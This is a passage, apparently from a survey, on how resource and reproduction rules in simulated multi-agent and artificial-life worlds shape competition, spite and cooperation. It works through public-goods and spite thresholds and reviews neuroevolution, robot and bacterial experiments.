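Bejjani's agents could take resources by force, but in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, agents can compete only by eating the food first. Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier ran this world for a million steps without giving rewards or resetting the agents or the food. An agent has a child each time it has kept its energy high enough for 140 steps, and it dies of old age at 650 steps, so it can have at most four children however much food it gathers.

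Food grows mainly beside other food. In the most fertile part of the map, each empty cell next to a single food item has a 0.2 percent chance per step of growing another. An isolated item has four such cells, so it produces a new item about every 125 steps. An agent uses up one item every 40 steps, so it can stay in one place only if it leaves about three well-separated items uneaten.

Two foraging strategies evolved and coexisted. Some agents travelled in straight lines and ate what they passed, while others stayed near a patch and let it spread. When Hamon and colleagues tested 50 evolved agents alone, nine ate less readily where food was plentiful. In a test where agents could reproduce, consumption rose as newcomers appeared, then fell again. These findings come mostly from one run. Restraint can evolve under this rule, but the population may destroy its food first. Three of the five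 runs collapsed after food and population grew too fast.

### Robots that reproduce by meeting

Robots can't build new bodies, so the number of bodies is fixed, like the amount of land. *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*, by Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues, uses this limit in a method called mEDEA. Each robot carries a genome that controls its movement and broadcasts it to any robot nearby. After 400 steps, the robot deletes its own genome and picks one at random from those it has received. A robot that has received none stays still until another robot passes.

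In Bredeche and colleagues' experiments, a genome spreads when its robot meets many others, and the robot needs energy only to keep running. In the simulations, they first let 100 robots move without using energy, then made them depend on food. The number of active robots dropped and then recovered, and the population died out in only 3 of 100 runs. Evolved robots gathered about as much energy as they used. Gathering more would have taken time away from meeting others.

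The food supply in that world shrinks as the population grows. There are 2,000 food items worth 100 units each, and the delay before an eaten item returns rises from 400 steps with 50 active robots to 4,000 steps with 100. The maximum harvest therefore falls from 500 units per step to 50, while the robots' total upkeep doubles from 50 to 100. The maximum harvest equals total upkeep at about 79 robots.

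In another experiment, the researchers added a "sun" that provided no energy and switched sides every 50 generations. In 59 percent of the runs they inspected, the robots came to gather beside it. Being near the sun helped a robot only because other robots went there too. When reproduction depends on meetings, agents may crowd into places that a food-based rule would lead them to avoid.

### Competing for the ground itself

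In some recent systems, agents compete for cells without needing food. In *Petri Dish NCA*, Zhang, Risi and Darlow (2025) place up to 15 neural cellular automata on one grid. A neural cellular automaton is a small neural network that repeatedly updates each cell based on the cells around it. Each network produces an attack pattern and a defence pattern for the cells it competes for. The better its attack matches a rival's defence in a cell, the stronger it is there.

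The program converts these strengths into shares that add up to one, so a network can gain territory only if another network or the background loses it. Ignoring the background, two networks with strengths of 0.2 and 0 get 55 and 45 percent of the cell, while two with strengths of 1 and 0 get 73 and 27 percent. A network with less than 40 percent loses its share to the others, so both networks survive in the first case but only the stronger one survives in the second.

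Each network in this system trains continuously to enlarge its total share of the territory. Its behaviour changes through learning, and no network has offspring, however much territory it holds. Zhang and colleagues plan to add evolution by letting a network that splits into separate patches become several lineages.

Competition for land often ends in a world that no longer changes. *Evolving Many Worlds* (Berdica, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports that one network may take over the grid, the borders may freeze, or the patterns may turn into noise. The method keeps a population of whole worlds and replaces the lowest scorers with mutated copies of the highest. A world scores well by differing from past worlds and from the others in the population. This produces moving clusters and colonies that seed distant ground, but because selection acts on whole worlds and uses novelty as the task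 score, the results are not evidence that competition for land preserves variety.

The same problem affects *Digital Ecosystems* (Darlow, 2026), a version that users can steer in a web browser. Some pairs of networks came to share territory in a fine checkerboard pattern. However, the training objective favours the smallest populations, and the program reseeds any network that has almost vanished. In its announcement, Sakana AI credits learning with pushing back networks that spread too far, but training should do this because the objective rewards balance. Darlow acknowledges that the reseeding helps maintain coexistence and that the observations are qualitative.

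Networks grew along walls and held enclaves behind them for more than a thousand steps. The rules of the experiment partly explain this, because a network can spread only into adjacent cells and a wall blocks some directions of attack.

### Setting the reward for fighting

Most of the choices in building such a world change what an agent gains by attacking a neighbour. That gain is roughly

p × (L + V) − (1 − p) × D − c

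where p is the chance of winning, L is what the winner recovers from the loser, V is the value of the loser's place, D is what the attacker loses if it dies, and c is the effort. All of these should be measured in resources that the agent could use for offspring.

Patchy food raises V. Suppose a good cell yields 3 units per round, a free cell elsewhere yields 1, and an agent expects to hold its cell for 20 rounds. Taking the good cell is worth 40 units. If every cell yielded 2 units and some were free, taking an occupied cell would be worth nothing, because the attacker could settle in a free one.

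Faster regrowth lowers the reward for fighting only while there is free land. If every cell in the even world were occupied and an agent without a cell got nothing, a cell would again be worth 40 units, and doubling the yield would raise its value to 80. Abundant food therefore makes fighting more attractive in a full world, though hungry agents may still fight over cells that are worth less.

If agents share the food around them instead of owning cells, killing one leaves more food for all its neighbours. The killer takes the whole risk but gets only part of the benefit. If it is one of ten survivors eating equally from a patch, it gets a tenth of the food the victim would have eaten.

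Where the program places newborns determines which agents benefit from an empty cell. If a child needs a free cell beside its parent, killing a neighbour makes room for the killer's child. If the program instead gives each vacancy to a random agent with enough resources to reproduce, a killer that is one of 100 such agents has a 1 percent chance of getting it. In Hamon and colleagues' world, a child appears on its parent's cell, so a birth never requires a vacancy.

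Bejjani and colleagues place the child directly behind its parent. The parent's attack reaches only the cells in front, so it can't hit the newborn unless one of them moves or the parent turns. Placing children close by also surrounds agents with relatives, so an attack on a random neighbour often removes a copy of the attacker's genome. Having relatives nearby can also favour the evolution of helping. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, agents evolved to feed their own offspring. *Evolution of Altruism and Spatial Dispersion*, by Montanier and Bredeche, reports a strong correlation between how widely agents spread and how altruistic they were, although other interactions in the world could hide it.

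If a newborn displaces a neighbour, every birth removes a competitor, as a successful fight would, but without the risk of fighting. Selection then favours breeding quickly, and a separate attack action adds little. But when half the neighbours are relatives, half of these births remove a relative, so the family grows by less than its number of births. This effect depends on the scale of competition, which is the share of competition that takes place among agents that interact.

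The fate of a dead agent's resources sets L. Suppose the victim held 20 units and 50 agents survive.

| What happens to the 20 units | What the killer gets |
|---|---|
| The winner takes them | 20 |
| They drop onto the victim's cell | 0 to 20, depending on who reaches them |
| The program divides them among the survivors | 0.4 |
| The program destroys them | 0 |

Echo uses the most generous of these rules for combat, and Bejjani and colleagues drop the resources onto the cell. To test whether agents will fight over land alone, an experimenter should remove the loot by dividing or destroying it. Destroying it is safe if the resource is food that regrows, but if it is a conserved resource such as biomass, each death would permanently lower the carrying capacity. In the example with 1,000 units of biomass and 10 in each body, 50 deaths would destroy half the material that future agents need.

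## Working out whether the world is zero-sum or positive-sum

Before running any agents, a designer can calculate from the chosen resource and reproduction rule which social behaviours can spread. Resources and births need separate checks because an act can make every agent richer and still leave the agent that performs it with fewer descendants than its rivals.

### Does any action raise the total?

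The designer first lists every event that adds the resource to the world and every event that removes it. Resources can enter when food grows, when outside customers pay for answers, or when the program gives newborns an endowment. They leave through upkeep, fees and fines, and through births and deaths in which some of the resource is lost. Then, for each action, the designer adds up the changes it causes in all agents' holdings, compared with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. If any available action has a positive sum, the world is positive-sum in resources.

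Whether an action raises the total depends on what would have happened without it. In the Energy Society, an agent might use 150 units of energy to solve an easy job worth 200. If no other agent would have solved it, the total rises by 50. If another agent solves it anyway, the two split the same 200 units, and the extra work lowers the total by 150. Delayed effects count too. An agent that eats the last plant in a patch gains a meal, but the total falls if the plant would have seeded several more.

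A world with a fixed total of resources can still be positive-sum, because agents may be leaving much of that total unused, as the blind agents did in the world with fixed biomass. The designer should therefore count the resources that agents can use.

### Whose place does a birth take?

The second check is whether an extra birth forces a death or prevents another birth. The earlier formula for carrying capacity gives a first answer. In the example with 100 cells and an upkeep of 5 units, food is the limit when 300 units arrive each round, so an act that adds 5 units per round makes room for one more agent. When 600 units arrive, the same act makes no room because every cell is already full. Most runs start with room to spare and end without it, so the designer should classify the world at the population size it will have for most of the run.

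Theorists such as Grafen and Archetti (2008) call a population of fixed total size inelastic. *How to distinguish altruism from spite* (2013) points out that when some individuals in such a population benefit, others must lose, and it matters a great deal which ones lose. The scale of competition, a, runs from 0, when none of the competition for reproduction is among agents that interact, to 1, when all of it is.

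| Where the extra child goes | Who loses a place | a |
|---|---|---|
| Free land with spare food | Nobody | 0 |
| A place taken from a random agent in a large population | Almost always a stranger | Close to 0 |
| One of four places reserved for the parent's group | The parent's own group | 1 |
| A reserved place half the time, any place otherwise | Both | 0.5 |

Biologists call the second case hard selection and the third soft selection. Suppose forty agents live in ten groups of four, each agent holds 1,000 units, and one group doubles its holdings. Under hard selection, all groups compete for the same forty places in proportion to their holdings, so the richer group gets 7.3 of them on average. Under soft selection, it still gets four. According to Taylor (1992), a paper on inclusive fitness, the evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton wrote in 1964 that altruism would spread more slowly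 if each group received a "standard-sized pool of reproductive potential".

A designer can also measure a by saving the state of the world and running two copies, one unchanged and one in which an agent receives an extra child. The designer then counts which agents have fewer descendants in the second copy. The share of this loss that falls on the parent's group, including the parent's own later children, is an estimate of a. With LLM agents this takes many repeats, because their outputs vary even when nothing else does.

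### When a contribution to the group spreads

The effect of a follows from a formula in Gardner (2004), in *Developments in the theory of social evolution*, a thesis on the theory of social behaviour. The same analysis appeared as a journal article, Gardner and West's *Spite and the scale of competition* (2004). It measures an agent's success against that of its average competitor:

fitness = own holdings / [a × group average + (1 − a) × population average]

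Let every agent begin with holdings H. An act then changes the actor's holdings by x and the average holdings in its group, actor included, by y. If there are many groups, one act barely moves the population average, so the actor's fitness is (H + x) / (H + a × y). This is greater than 1, and selection favours the act, when

x > a × y

A public good is something that benefits every member of a group, whoever paid for it. Suppose the program forms groups of n agents at random. One agent pays c, the world multiplies the payment by r, and all n members split the result equally. The payer gets back rc/n, and the group as a whole gains rc − c, so

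x = rc/n − c

y = (r − 1)c/n

Substituting these into x > a × y and multiplying both sides by n/c gives r − n > a(r − 1). Selection therefore favours contributing when

a < (r − n) / (r − 1)

For example, if n is 4, r is 5 and c is 10, the contribution of 10 units becomes 50, and each member receives 12.5. The contributor ends up 2.5 units ahead, each groupmate gains 12.5, and the group average rises by 10. Contributing spreads only if a is below 0.25. The next table shows the contributor's expected offspring if everyone started with 1,000 units.

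| a | Average competitor's holdings | Contributor's expected offspring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.0025 |
| 0.25 | 1,002.5 | 1.0000 |
| 0.5 | 1,005 | 0.9975 |
| 1 | 1,010 | 0.9926 |

The contributor holds 1,002.5 units in every row, so only its competitors' holdings make the difference. Larger groups lower the threshold because the payer gets back a smaller share:

| Group size | Highest a at r = 3 | Highest a at r = 5 | Highest a at r = 10 |
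|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 4 | never spreads | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 8 | never spreads | never spreads | 0.22 |

Cooperation doesn't always spread when it makes the total grow, though people often assume it will. Any r above 1 makes the total grow, but with n = 4 and r = 3, contributing 10 units raises the group's total by 20 and leaves the contributor with 2.5 fewer. Contributing is therefore a losing strategy even when a is 0 and there is room for everyone's children.

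When a is 1, contributing loses at any r, because the condition would require a group of fewer than one agent. If r is 100, for example, an agent that contributes 10 units gains a net 240, while each groupmate gains 250. If the four then compete for four places in proportion to their holdings, the contributor's expected number of children is 0.994, slightly fewer than if it had kept its 10 units.

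Growth can even help the agents that don't contribute. *Frequency Dependence and Cooperation* (Ross-Gillespie, Gardner and colleagues, 2007) models bacteria in which cheats grow faster than cooperators by a fraction b. Over a growth period of length T, the number of cheats per cooperator is multiplied by e^(bT). If cheats grow 10 percent faster, this factor is 1.65 after 5 units of time and 2.72 after 10. When more cooperators make the growth period longer, cheats have more time to outgrow them.

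Local competition also undermines exchange between two agents. If they trade favours and each gains 5 units, but they compete only with each other for two places, neither gains any offspring. West, Gardner and colleagues suggest in *Cooperation and the scale of competition in humans* that local competition can be a problem for explanations of cooperation that rely on reciprocity, punishment or policing. In a group of four, though, the same trade raises the group average by only 2.5, so the two traders gain an advantage over the other two even when a is 1. Full local competition rules out goods that the whole group shares equally, but partnerships within the group can still spread.

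A designer can remove competition inside groups by giving each group places in proportion to its total holdings and then drawing the parents within the group by lottery. A contributor would have the same chance of reproducing as its groupmates, so contributing would spread whenever r is above 1, as long as there are many groups. Kümmerli, van den Berg and colleagues (2010) tested a version of this with bacteria in *Repression of competition favours cooperation*, and cooperators increased.

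### When harming a groupmate spreads

The condition x > a × y also covers spite. Suppose an agent pays c to destroy d units belonging to one groupmate. Then x is −c and y is −(c + d)/n, and selection favours the attack when

a > nc / (c + d)

When a is 1, this simplifies to d > (n − 1)c. In a group of four, an attack that costs 10 units must destroy more than 30 to spread. If it destroys 50, the attacker keeps 990 units while the group average falls to 985, so the attacker has 1.005 children on average. An attack that destroys 70 spreads whenever a is above 0.5. At an a of 0.4, neither this attack nor the contribution in the earlier example would spread.

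Sabotage that uses little energy can easily meet this condition. In the Energy Society, cancelling a job used 10 units. If the five agents had competed for offspring only with each other, in proportion to their energy, an attack would have needed to destroy more than four times what the attacker lost. Cancelling a 200-unit job that one rival would otherwise have won would then have helped the attacker as long as the attacker lost less than 50 units in total, including any income missed by using up a turn.

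Hamilton derived the condition for spite from relatedness, which measures how much more likely another individual is to carry the actor's genes than an average member of the population. Hamilton's rule is that selection favours an act if RB > C, where C is the fitness the actor loses, B is the fitness the recipient gains and R is their relatedness. Harming the recipient makes B negative, so an act that lowers the fitness of both can satisfy the rule only if R is negative.

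In a population of N, an individual's average relatedness to the population, including itself, is zero by definition. Since its relatedness to itself is 1, its average relatedness to the others must be −1/(N − 1). When N is 4, this is −1/3, and RB > C becomes d > 3c, the same condition as before. In a population of a million, d would have to be about a million times c. Hamilton therefore dismissed spite as the "final infection that kills failing twigs of the evolutionary tree".

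Gardner accepts that spite needs a tiny population but argues that only an agent's competitors count towards the population's size. A world with a million agents can therefore select for spite if each agent competes mainly with three neighbours. *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas Aeruginosa* (Inglis, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) supports this prediction with evidence that local competition favoured spiteful strains of the bacterium more than global competition did.

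Researchers disagree about whether to call such an attack spite. Boyd argued in 1982 that if harming a rival leaves the attacker with more offspring, the attack is selfish. Gardner prefers to treat the relief from competition as part of the negative relatedness. An experimenter can avoid the dispute by recording an attack's effects on holdings and on offspring separately.

### Small populations and relatives

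The two thresholds assume many groups, small effects, no kinship beyond chance, and a number of offspring that rises in proportion to holdings. Reproduction by rank breaks the last assumption. If each group's two richest members had two children each, the contributor in the example would rank last and have none.

Experiments with LLM agents often violate the assumption that there are many groups. In a small population, a single contribution raises the population average appreciably, even if competition is spread evenly across all the agents. In the example, one contribution adds 40 units to the total, so the average rises by 40/N. The contributor's own gain of 2.5 exceeds that rise only if there are more than 16 agents. With 12 agents, the average rises by 3.3, and contributors become a smaller share of the population even though *a* is nominally 0. A designer who tests cooperation with a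 dozen agents might blame selfish prompts for this decline when the population size made it unavoidable.

*Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) derived this effect in general form. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that rare mutants can't displace. In a finite population, an agent playing such a strategy acts to raise its own payoff and lower its competitors' payoffs, and the smaller the population, the more it tries to lower theirs. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* applies the idea to contests that players can choose to enter at a cost. Evolved players enter more often and put in more effort than players who care only about their own payoff.

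Ross-Gillespie and colleagues show that when contributors and cheats differ only slightly, the cheats' relative fitness is nearly the same whatever their share of the population. If the differences are larger, cheats can do better when they are rare than when they are common. In that case, an experiment that starts with half the population cooperating may end differently from one that starts with a single cooperator.

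Kinship changes the threshold because a contributor's relatives contribute too. Let k be the share of the group, actor included, that carries the same contributing prompt, and suppose such prompts are still rare in the population as a whole. The condition becomes

a < (kr − 1) / [k(r − 1)]

With no relatives, k is 1/n and the formula reduces to the earlier one. If two of four members contribute and r is 5, each contributor ends up 15 units ahead and the group average rises by 20, so contributing spreads whenever a is below 0.75, compared with 0.25 for a lone contributor. At r = 3, where a lone contributor always loses, the threshold becomes 0.5. But when a is 1, no family smaller than the whole group benefits from contributing.

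Placing children beside their parents raises k, which should help cooperation, as Hamilton expected, but it often raises a as well. Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, discusses a simulation by Wilson and colleagues of organisms that move little, in which the benefit of helping relatives and the disadvantage of competing with them appeared to balance exactly. According to Gardner, Taylor showed mathematically that the same balance holds in standard models, however much the organisms move. *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) shows that Hamilton's rule still works in such cases if relatedness is measured against local competitors, and a 2002 review by West and colleagues covers the later work on competition between relatives. However, Whitlock and Van Dyken (2011), in *Altruism in viscous populations revisited*, report that the two effects don't exactly cancel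 even in the island model, a standard model of separate groups linked by migration. Still, a designer who keeps families together to encourage cooperation should also let productive groups send their extra children elsewhere.

### Using up a commons

So far r has been a constant, but in a world with food it depends on how much food the agents have left to grow. Agents that share a pasture or a fishing ground may use it up. The ecologist Garrett Hardin called this the tragedy of the commons in a 1968 essay, arguing that "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all". *Tragedy Revisited* (2018) recounts how Elinor Ostrom, who later won a Nobel prize, challenged Hardin's view that only property rights or government regulation could prevent the tragedy.

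The formula for public goods also applies to restraint. Suppose an agent leaves one unit of food uneaten, and it grows into three units that everyone on the patch shares equally. The agent has in effect contributed 1 unit to a public good with an r of 3. If ten agents share the patch, the agent gets back 0.3 units, so selection favours eating the food at once. If only two share it, the agent gets back 1.5 units, and restraint can spread as long as a is below 0.5.

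Overuse can end in what biologists call evolutionary suicide, in which, as *Averting Evolutionary Suicide from the Tragedy of the Commons* puts it, "the social good on which they depend ceases to exist". But a commons doesn't always collapse. *Harvesting the Commons* models a renewable resource that anyone may harvest at a cost. When the population is small relative to that cost, people acting separately harvest at the best rate for everyone, because the resource isn't scarce enough for one person's harvest to affect anyone else. When the population is large relative to the cost, they overharvest. If a designer lowers the cost of harvesting, agents may therefore destroy a commons that had been stable.

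### When a shrinking population rescues cooperation

Defectors, agents that take the benefit without contributing, can also shrink their own population. If agents interact with whoever is nearby, a smaller population means smaller groups, and a lone contributor gets back a larger share of its contribution. *Evolutionary games and population dynamics* (Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli, 2006) models this process, and *Ecological public goods games* (Hauert, Wakano and Doebeli, 2008) analyses the model in full.

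Each interaction group in the model has N places, and a fraction z of the places is vacant on average. Contributing costs 1 unit, and the members present share the multiplied contributions. An agent that finds no partners gets nothing and pays nothing. A defector's average advantage over a cooperator is

F = 1 + (r − 1) × z^(N−1) − (r/N) × (1 − z^N) / (1 − z)

With no vacancies, the defector's advantage is 1 − r/N, so cooperators do better only if r is greater than N, as in the earlier formula when a is 0. Vacancies reduce this advantage. With N = 8 and r = 4, cooperators do better once more than about 52 percent of places are empty.

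The model then lets payoffs determine births. Each type's numbers grow at a rate of

z × (payoff + b) − d

where b is a basic birth rate and d is the death rate. As defectors spread, payoffs and births fall, the population thins out, and its groups shrink until contributing pays. Cooperators then increase, the population grows, and larger groups give the advantage back to defectors. The table shows the outcomes for groups of up to eight with b set to 1.

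| Death rate | Low r | Both types coexist | Only cooperators remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Only defectors remain | r from 2.55 to 7.10 | r above 7.10 |
| 1.2 | The population dies out | r from 2.37 to 6.53 | r above 6.53 |

If groups were always full, cooperators would need an r above 8. The feedback lets them persist at less than a third of that value, but only alongside defectors. At the higher death rate, the population can die out at any r if it starts too sparse or with too many defectors. Near the boundary with extinction, the two types can also cycle indefinitely. Hauert and colleagues missed these cycles at first, then reported in a 2006 correction that they occur only in a very small range of r.

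The rescue works only if groups can shrink with the population, for example because agents interact only with those on neighbouring cells. Many programs for LLM agents would prevent this by fixing the group size. If a program always fills each group to eight, however few agents are alive, contributing is still worthwhile only when r is above 8.

### When the agents and the environment cycle

The environment can also change which behaviour does better. In *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (Weitz, Eksin and colleagues, 2016), the payoffs of a two-player game depend on the state of a shared resource. In the first example, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the environment is rich, so defecting is better whatever the other player does.

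| Own action, other's action | Payoff in a rich environment | Payoff in a depleted one |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 5 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 1 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 3 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 0 |

In the depleted environment, cooperating is better whatever the other player does. The environment's state E runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (rich) and changes at the rate

E × (1 − E) × [θx − (1 − x)]

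where x is the share of cooperators and θ is how fast cooperators restore the environment relative to how fast defectors degrade it. With θ = 2, the environment improves whenever more than a third of the population cooperates.

These rules produce a cycle. Cooperators take over a depleted world and restore it, then defectors invade the rich world and deplete it until cooperators do better again. In this example, the cycle repeats forever at the same size. Oddly, the example gives mutual cooperation a higher payoff in a depleted world than in a rich one, but Weitz and colleagues also analyse payoffs without this feature.

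With those more general payoffs, the swings may grow until the world spends longer and longer near each extreme, or they may die down to a steady mixture. Which happens depends on how much better a cooperator does than a defector in the depleted world, especially when its partner defects. In one of the paper's examples, a cooperator facing a defector in the depleted world gets 1 unit, a defector in the same position would get 0.75, and the swings grow. By the paper's formula, raising the cooperator's payoff above 1.5 would make the swings die down and so avert the tragedy.

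The model assumes that depletion makes cooperation advantageous, so a designer has to check whether this is true of a given world. For example, an agent that plants food in a bare field might benefit if it can harvest most of the crop, but not if the nearest rival eats it first. Cooperators can also die out in a small population. They can recover from 1 percent of an infinite population, but at that share of a population of twenty there are probably none left, and the cycle can restart only if mutation produces a new cooperator.

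Later models make the environment more realistic. According to *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026), Tilman and colleagues extended the approach to environments that renew themselves, decay or have tipping points. *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons* (2019) simulates individual agents to study the effects of chance and location. In *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024), each place has its own resource, and the cycle gives way to a steady state if the resources update quickly enough. If cooperation rises in a short run, the experimenter should extend the run through several rounds of depletion and regrowth, because the rise may be only part of a cycle.

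### Scarce food and scarce places

Scarcity can select for cooperation rather than selfishness, as it does in the model of ecological public goods. At r = 4 and N = 8, the model's equations give a steady mixture in which cooperators make up about 18 percent of the population when the death rate is 0.8, and about 45 percent when it is 1.2. Population density is the same at both death rates, with about 48 percent of places occupied. The population with the higher death rate needs more cooperation to maintain that density, and only that population can die out.

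*Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Invasion of Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Zhang and Hui, 2011) likewise finds that high mortality can help cooperators invade. In the model, this works only if cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance, which is easier in a sparse population.

Scarce food and scarce places have different effects. In the world with 100 cells, halving the food from 300 units to 150 reduces the population from 60 to 30 and leaves 70 cells empty. If agents interact with their neighbours, each then has fewer partners, so a contributor keeps more of what it produces. Halving the number of cells instead leaves all 50 occupied, so groups stay large. If children must also settle next to their parents, every birth takes a neighbour's place. Scarce food can have a similar effect if neighbours all eat from the same patch, because a growing family then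 starves the agents it interacts with.

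## What experiments show about resource rules and cooperation

Theory predicts that global competition favours cooperation and local competition favours spite. Researchers can test this by changing only how a population passes from one generation to the next. In 2004 Griffin, West and Buckling used this method to study cooperation in the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, and Inglis and colleagues later adapted the design to study spite.

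### Bacteria that share iron

These bacteria often run short of iron because most of it is in a form they can't absorb. Normal cells release a siderophore, a molecule that captures iron, and any nearby cell can take up the captured iron. The cheats in the experiment were mutants that made no siderophore. When iron was plentiful, the mutants outgrew normal cells, so making the siderophore slows a cell's growth. When iron was scarce, cultures containing normal cells grew denser, and the mutants grew better beside normal cells than alone. Making the siderophore is therefore cooperative, since it helps other cells despite slowing the maker's growth. The world is positive-sum in resources because the siderophore raises the supply of usable iron.

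Each population lived in 12 tubes and began with equal numbers of cooperators and cheats. The researchers started each tube from a single clone for high relatedness, so all its cells were of one type, and from two clones for low relatedness. The cells grew for a day, about seven generations, and the researchers then took the founders of the next set of tubes from them. They repeated this transfer six times. Each of the four treatments had four populations.

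The transfer method set the scale of competition. Under global competition, the researchers mixed the cultures from all the tubes, spread the mixture on a plate and picked colonies at random, so a tube twice as dense as another supplied about twice as many founders. Under local competition, they plated each tube separately and took the same number of colonies from each, so a denser tube supplied no more founders than the others. Both rules are relative, and reproduction is zero-sum at every transfer because the number of founders is fixed. Global competition is the hard selection described earlier, and local competition is soft selection.

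Cooperators did better when relatedness was high and when competition was global, and relatedness mattered less when competition was more local. Relatedness, the scale of competition and their interaction explained 94 percent of the variation in the final share of cooperators. That share rose significantly in one treatment, fell significantly in two and did not change significantly in the fourth.

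The rise presumably occurred where both conditions helped. The other treatment showed no change because, when every tube holds one clone and supplies the same number of founders, only chance can alter the mix. This result is consistent with the earlier formula for relatives, in which the threshold for *a* is 1 when the whole group carries the contributing trait.

Cheats gained only in the two treatments with mixed tubes. Global competition helped cooperators there too, because chance put two cooperating clones in some tubes and those tubes grew well. But in every tube that held both types, the cheats outgrew the cooperators before the transfer. Global competition between groups can reverse the cheats' gains within groups only if the groups differ enough.

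### Bacteria that poison their neighbours

Inglis and colleagues kept the two methods of transfer but replaced the shared good with a toxin. The strain that makes the toxin is immune to it, while a second strain is sensitive. Making the toxin uses up resources and may require the cell to burst, so it harms both the producer and the sensitive strain and lowers the total.

Their model puts two founders in each patch. Making the toxin lowers a producer's growth by c, exposure lowers a sensitive cell's growth by d, and p is the share of producers in the whole population. With two independently chosen founders per patch, a producer's relative fitness is roughly

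1 + (1 − p) × [a(c + d)/2 + (1 − a)pd − c]

When producers are very rare, this exceeds 1 if *a* is greater than 2c/(c + d), which is the same as the earlier condition for spite in a group of two. The model also shows what happens once spite is common. The next table uses a cost of 0.01 and a harm of 0.10.

| Share of producers | Producer's fitness, global competition | Producer's fitness, local competition |
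|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.9911 | 1.0446 |
| 50 percent | 1.0200 | 1.0225 |
| 90 percent | 1.0080 | 1.0045 |

Spite needs local competition to spread only while it is rare. A few toxin-producing cells poison a negligible part of a large population, but when half the cells produce the toxin, many sensitive cells throughout the population have a producer next to them. Producers then gain even when they compete with distant cells. An experiment that starts with half the agents spiteful could therefore show spite spreading under a rule that would have eliminated a single spiteful mutant.

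The main experiment started with producers at 50 percent, where the model predicts that the scale of competition has only a small effect. Local competition still favoured producers more than global competition did. Producers also did better in tubes founded by two clones than in tubes founded by one, because a producer surrounded by its own clone has no competitors to poison. Mixed tubes and local competition favoured the toxin but had worked against sharing iron.

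The two strains differed in more than the toxin, so Inglis and colleagues also tested a mutant of the producing strain that couldn't make it. They concluded that the toxin was the main cause of the difference in fitness.

### Cheats in a growing population

Both of those experiments fix the number of founders at each transfer. Ross-Gillespie and colleagues instead followed cooperators and cheats through a single period of growth in shaken liquid, where every cell had similar access to the siderophores. A cell divides when it has enough resources, however much the others have, so the rule is absolute. Until growth stops, extra offspring add to the population and the world is positive-sum at both levels.

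The researchers mixed cheats with cooperators, using three pairs of strains and ratios from about 1 to 1,000 up to 100 to 1. Cultures that started with mostly cheats ended about a tenth as dense as those where cheats were scarce. When cheats were common, they also gained less on cooperators, as the model of growth periods described earlier predicts. Their gains depended less on how common they were when the researchers stopped growth after 6 hours instead of 24.

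Cooperation made the whole population larger here, but as in the earlier public goods example, having room for everyone's offspring did not stop cheats from spreading. In two of the three pairs, cheats were at least as fit as cooperators even when they made up nearly all of the culture, so they would probably have taken over eventually. In the third pair, their share fell once they were common.

### Agents that evolved to feed their young

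In bacterial experiments, researchers usually choose the competing types in advance. *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, by Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, instead starts with 2,000 agents with random neural networks and tests whether helping appears at all. One of the agents' actions passes 20 units of energy, the value of one plant, to the agent in front. Nothing rewards this action. Children inherit their parent's network with small random changes. Each birth takes a fixed amount of energy, so the reproduction rule is absolute.

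Reproduction is close to zero-sum once the population is large. The grid has 10,000 cells, and each cell without a plant has a 0.3 percent chance per step of growing one, so at most about 30 plants, or 600 units of energy, appear each step. An agent that acts on every step uses 1.1 units. Leaving aside the energy that births add, the food supports about 545 such agents, far fewer than the program's limit of 2,500. Once there are more than about 545, an extra child mostly eats food that another agent would have eaten.

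Feeding a child transfers energy without creating any, but it can still increase the parent's number of descendants if the energy helps the child more than it would help the parent. The researchers varied this benefit by making infants, agents younger than 100 steps, worse at eating, moving or extracting energy from plants. For example, an infant that extracted only half the energy might get 10 units from a plant, but could get 20 if its parent ate the plant and passed the energy on.

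Twenty populations ran for 500,000 steps at each setting. Agents fed others more where feeding extended an infant's life more, and they fed their own offspring more than chance encounters would explain. Hamilton's rule predicts this, since a child is almost a copy of its parent. The estimated benefit accounted for about a quarter of the variation in feeding, measured on a logarithmic scale.

That estimate is flawed because it compares the lifespans of infants that received food with those of infants that didn't, and an infant that dies early has less time to receive any. Fed infants would therefore tend to have longer lifespans even if feeding did nothing, and the difference would probably be larger in harsh settings where many infants die young.

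Two further sets of runs give better evidence about the cause. In one, agents could no longer tell their own offspring from other infants. In the other, each newborn appeared at a random place instead of beside its parent. Both changes weakened the link between the benefit and the feeding, and random birthplaces weakened it more. Scattering the young should by itself help altruism, because parent and child compete less for the same plants, but the loss of contact between them evidently outweighed this.

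In this world, the helpful act left total energy unchanged, but it spread because the same energy led to more offspring in a child's body than in its parent's. An experimenter who checked only whether actions raise total energy would have ruled out cooperation here.

### Sharing that a group score selected

Chaturvedi and colleagues also combine a positive-sum activity with a zero-sum one. Grazing adds new resources to the world, while resources flow automatically from the richer agent to the poorer when two agents overlap. Each agent inherits some of its neural wiring from its parent, with mutations, and reproduces according to the absolute threshold described earlier.

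A second process selects among groups. In each of 2,000 generations, a program scores 50 groups by their members' net intake of resources and their ages, then uses the best groups to adjust the parameters that all members of a group share. Over the generations, agents received more through exchange, although the score did not count exchange. Agents also switched during their lives between living mainly on grazing and mainly on what they got from others. The paper concludes that this division of roles can help a group avoid using up a commons.

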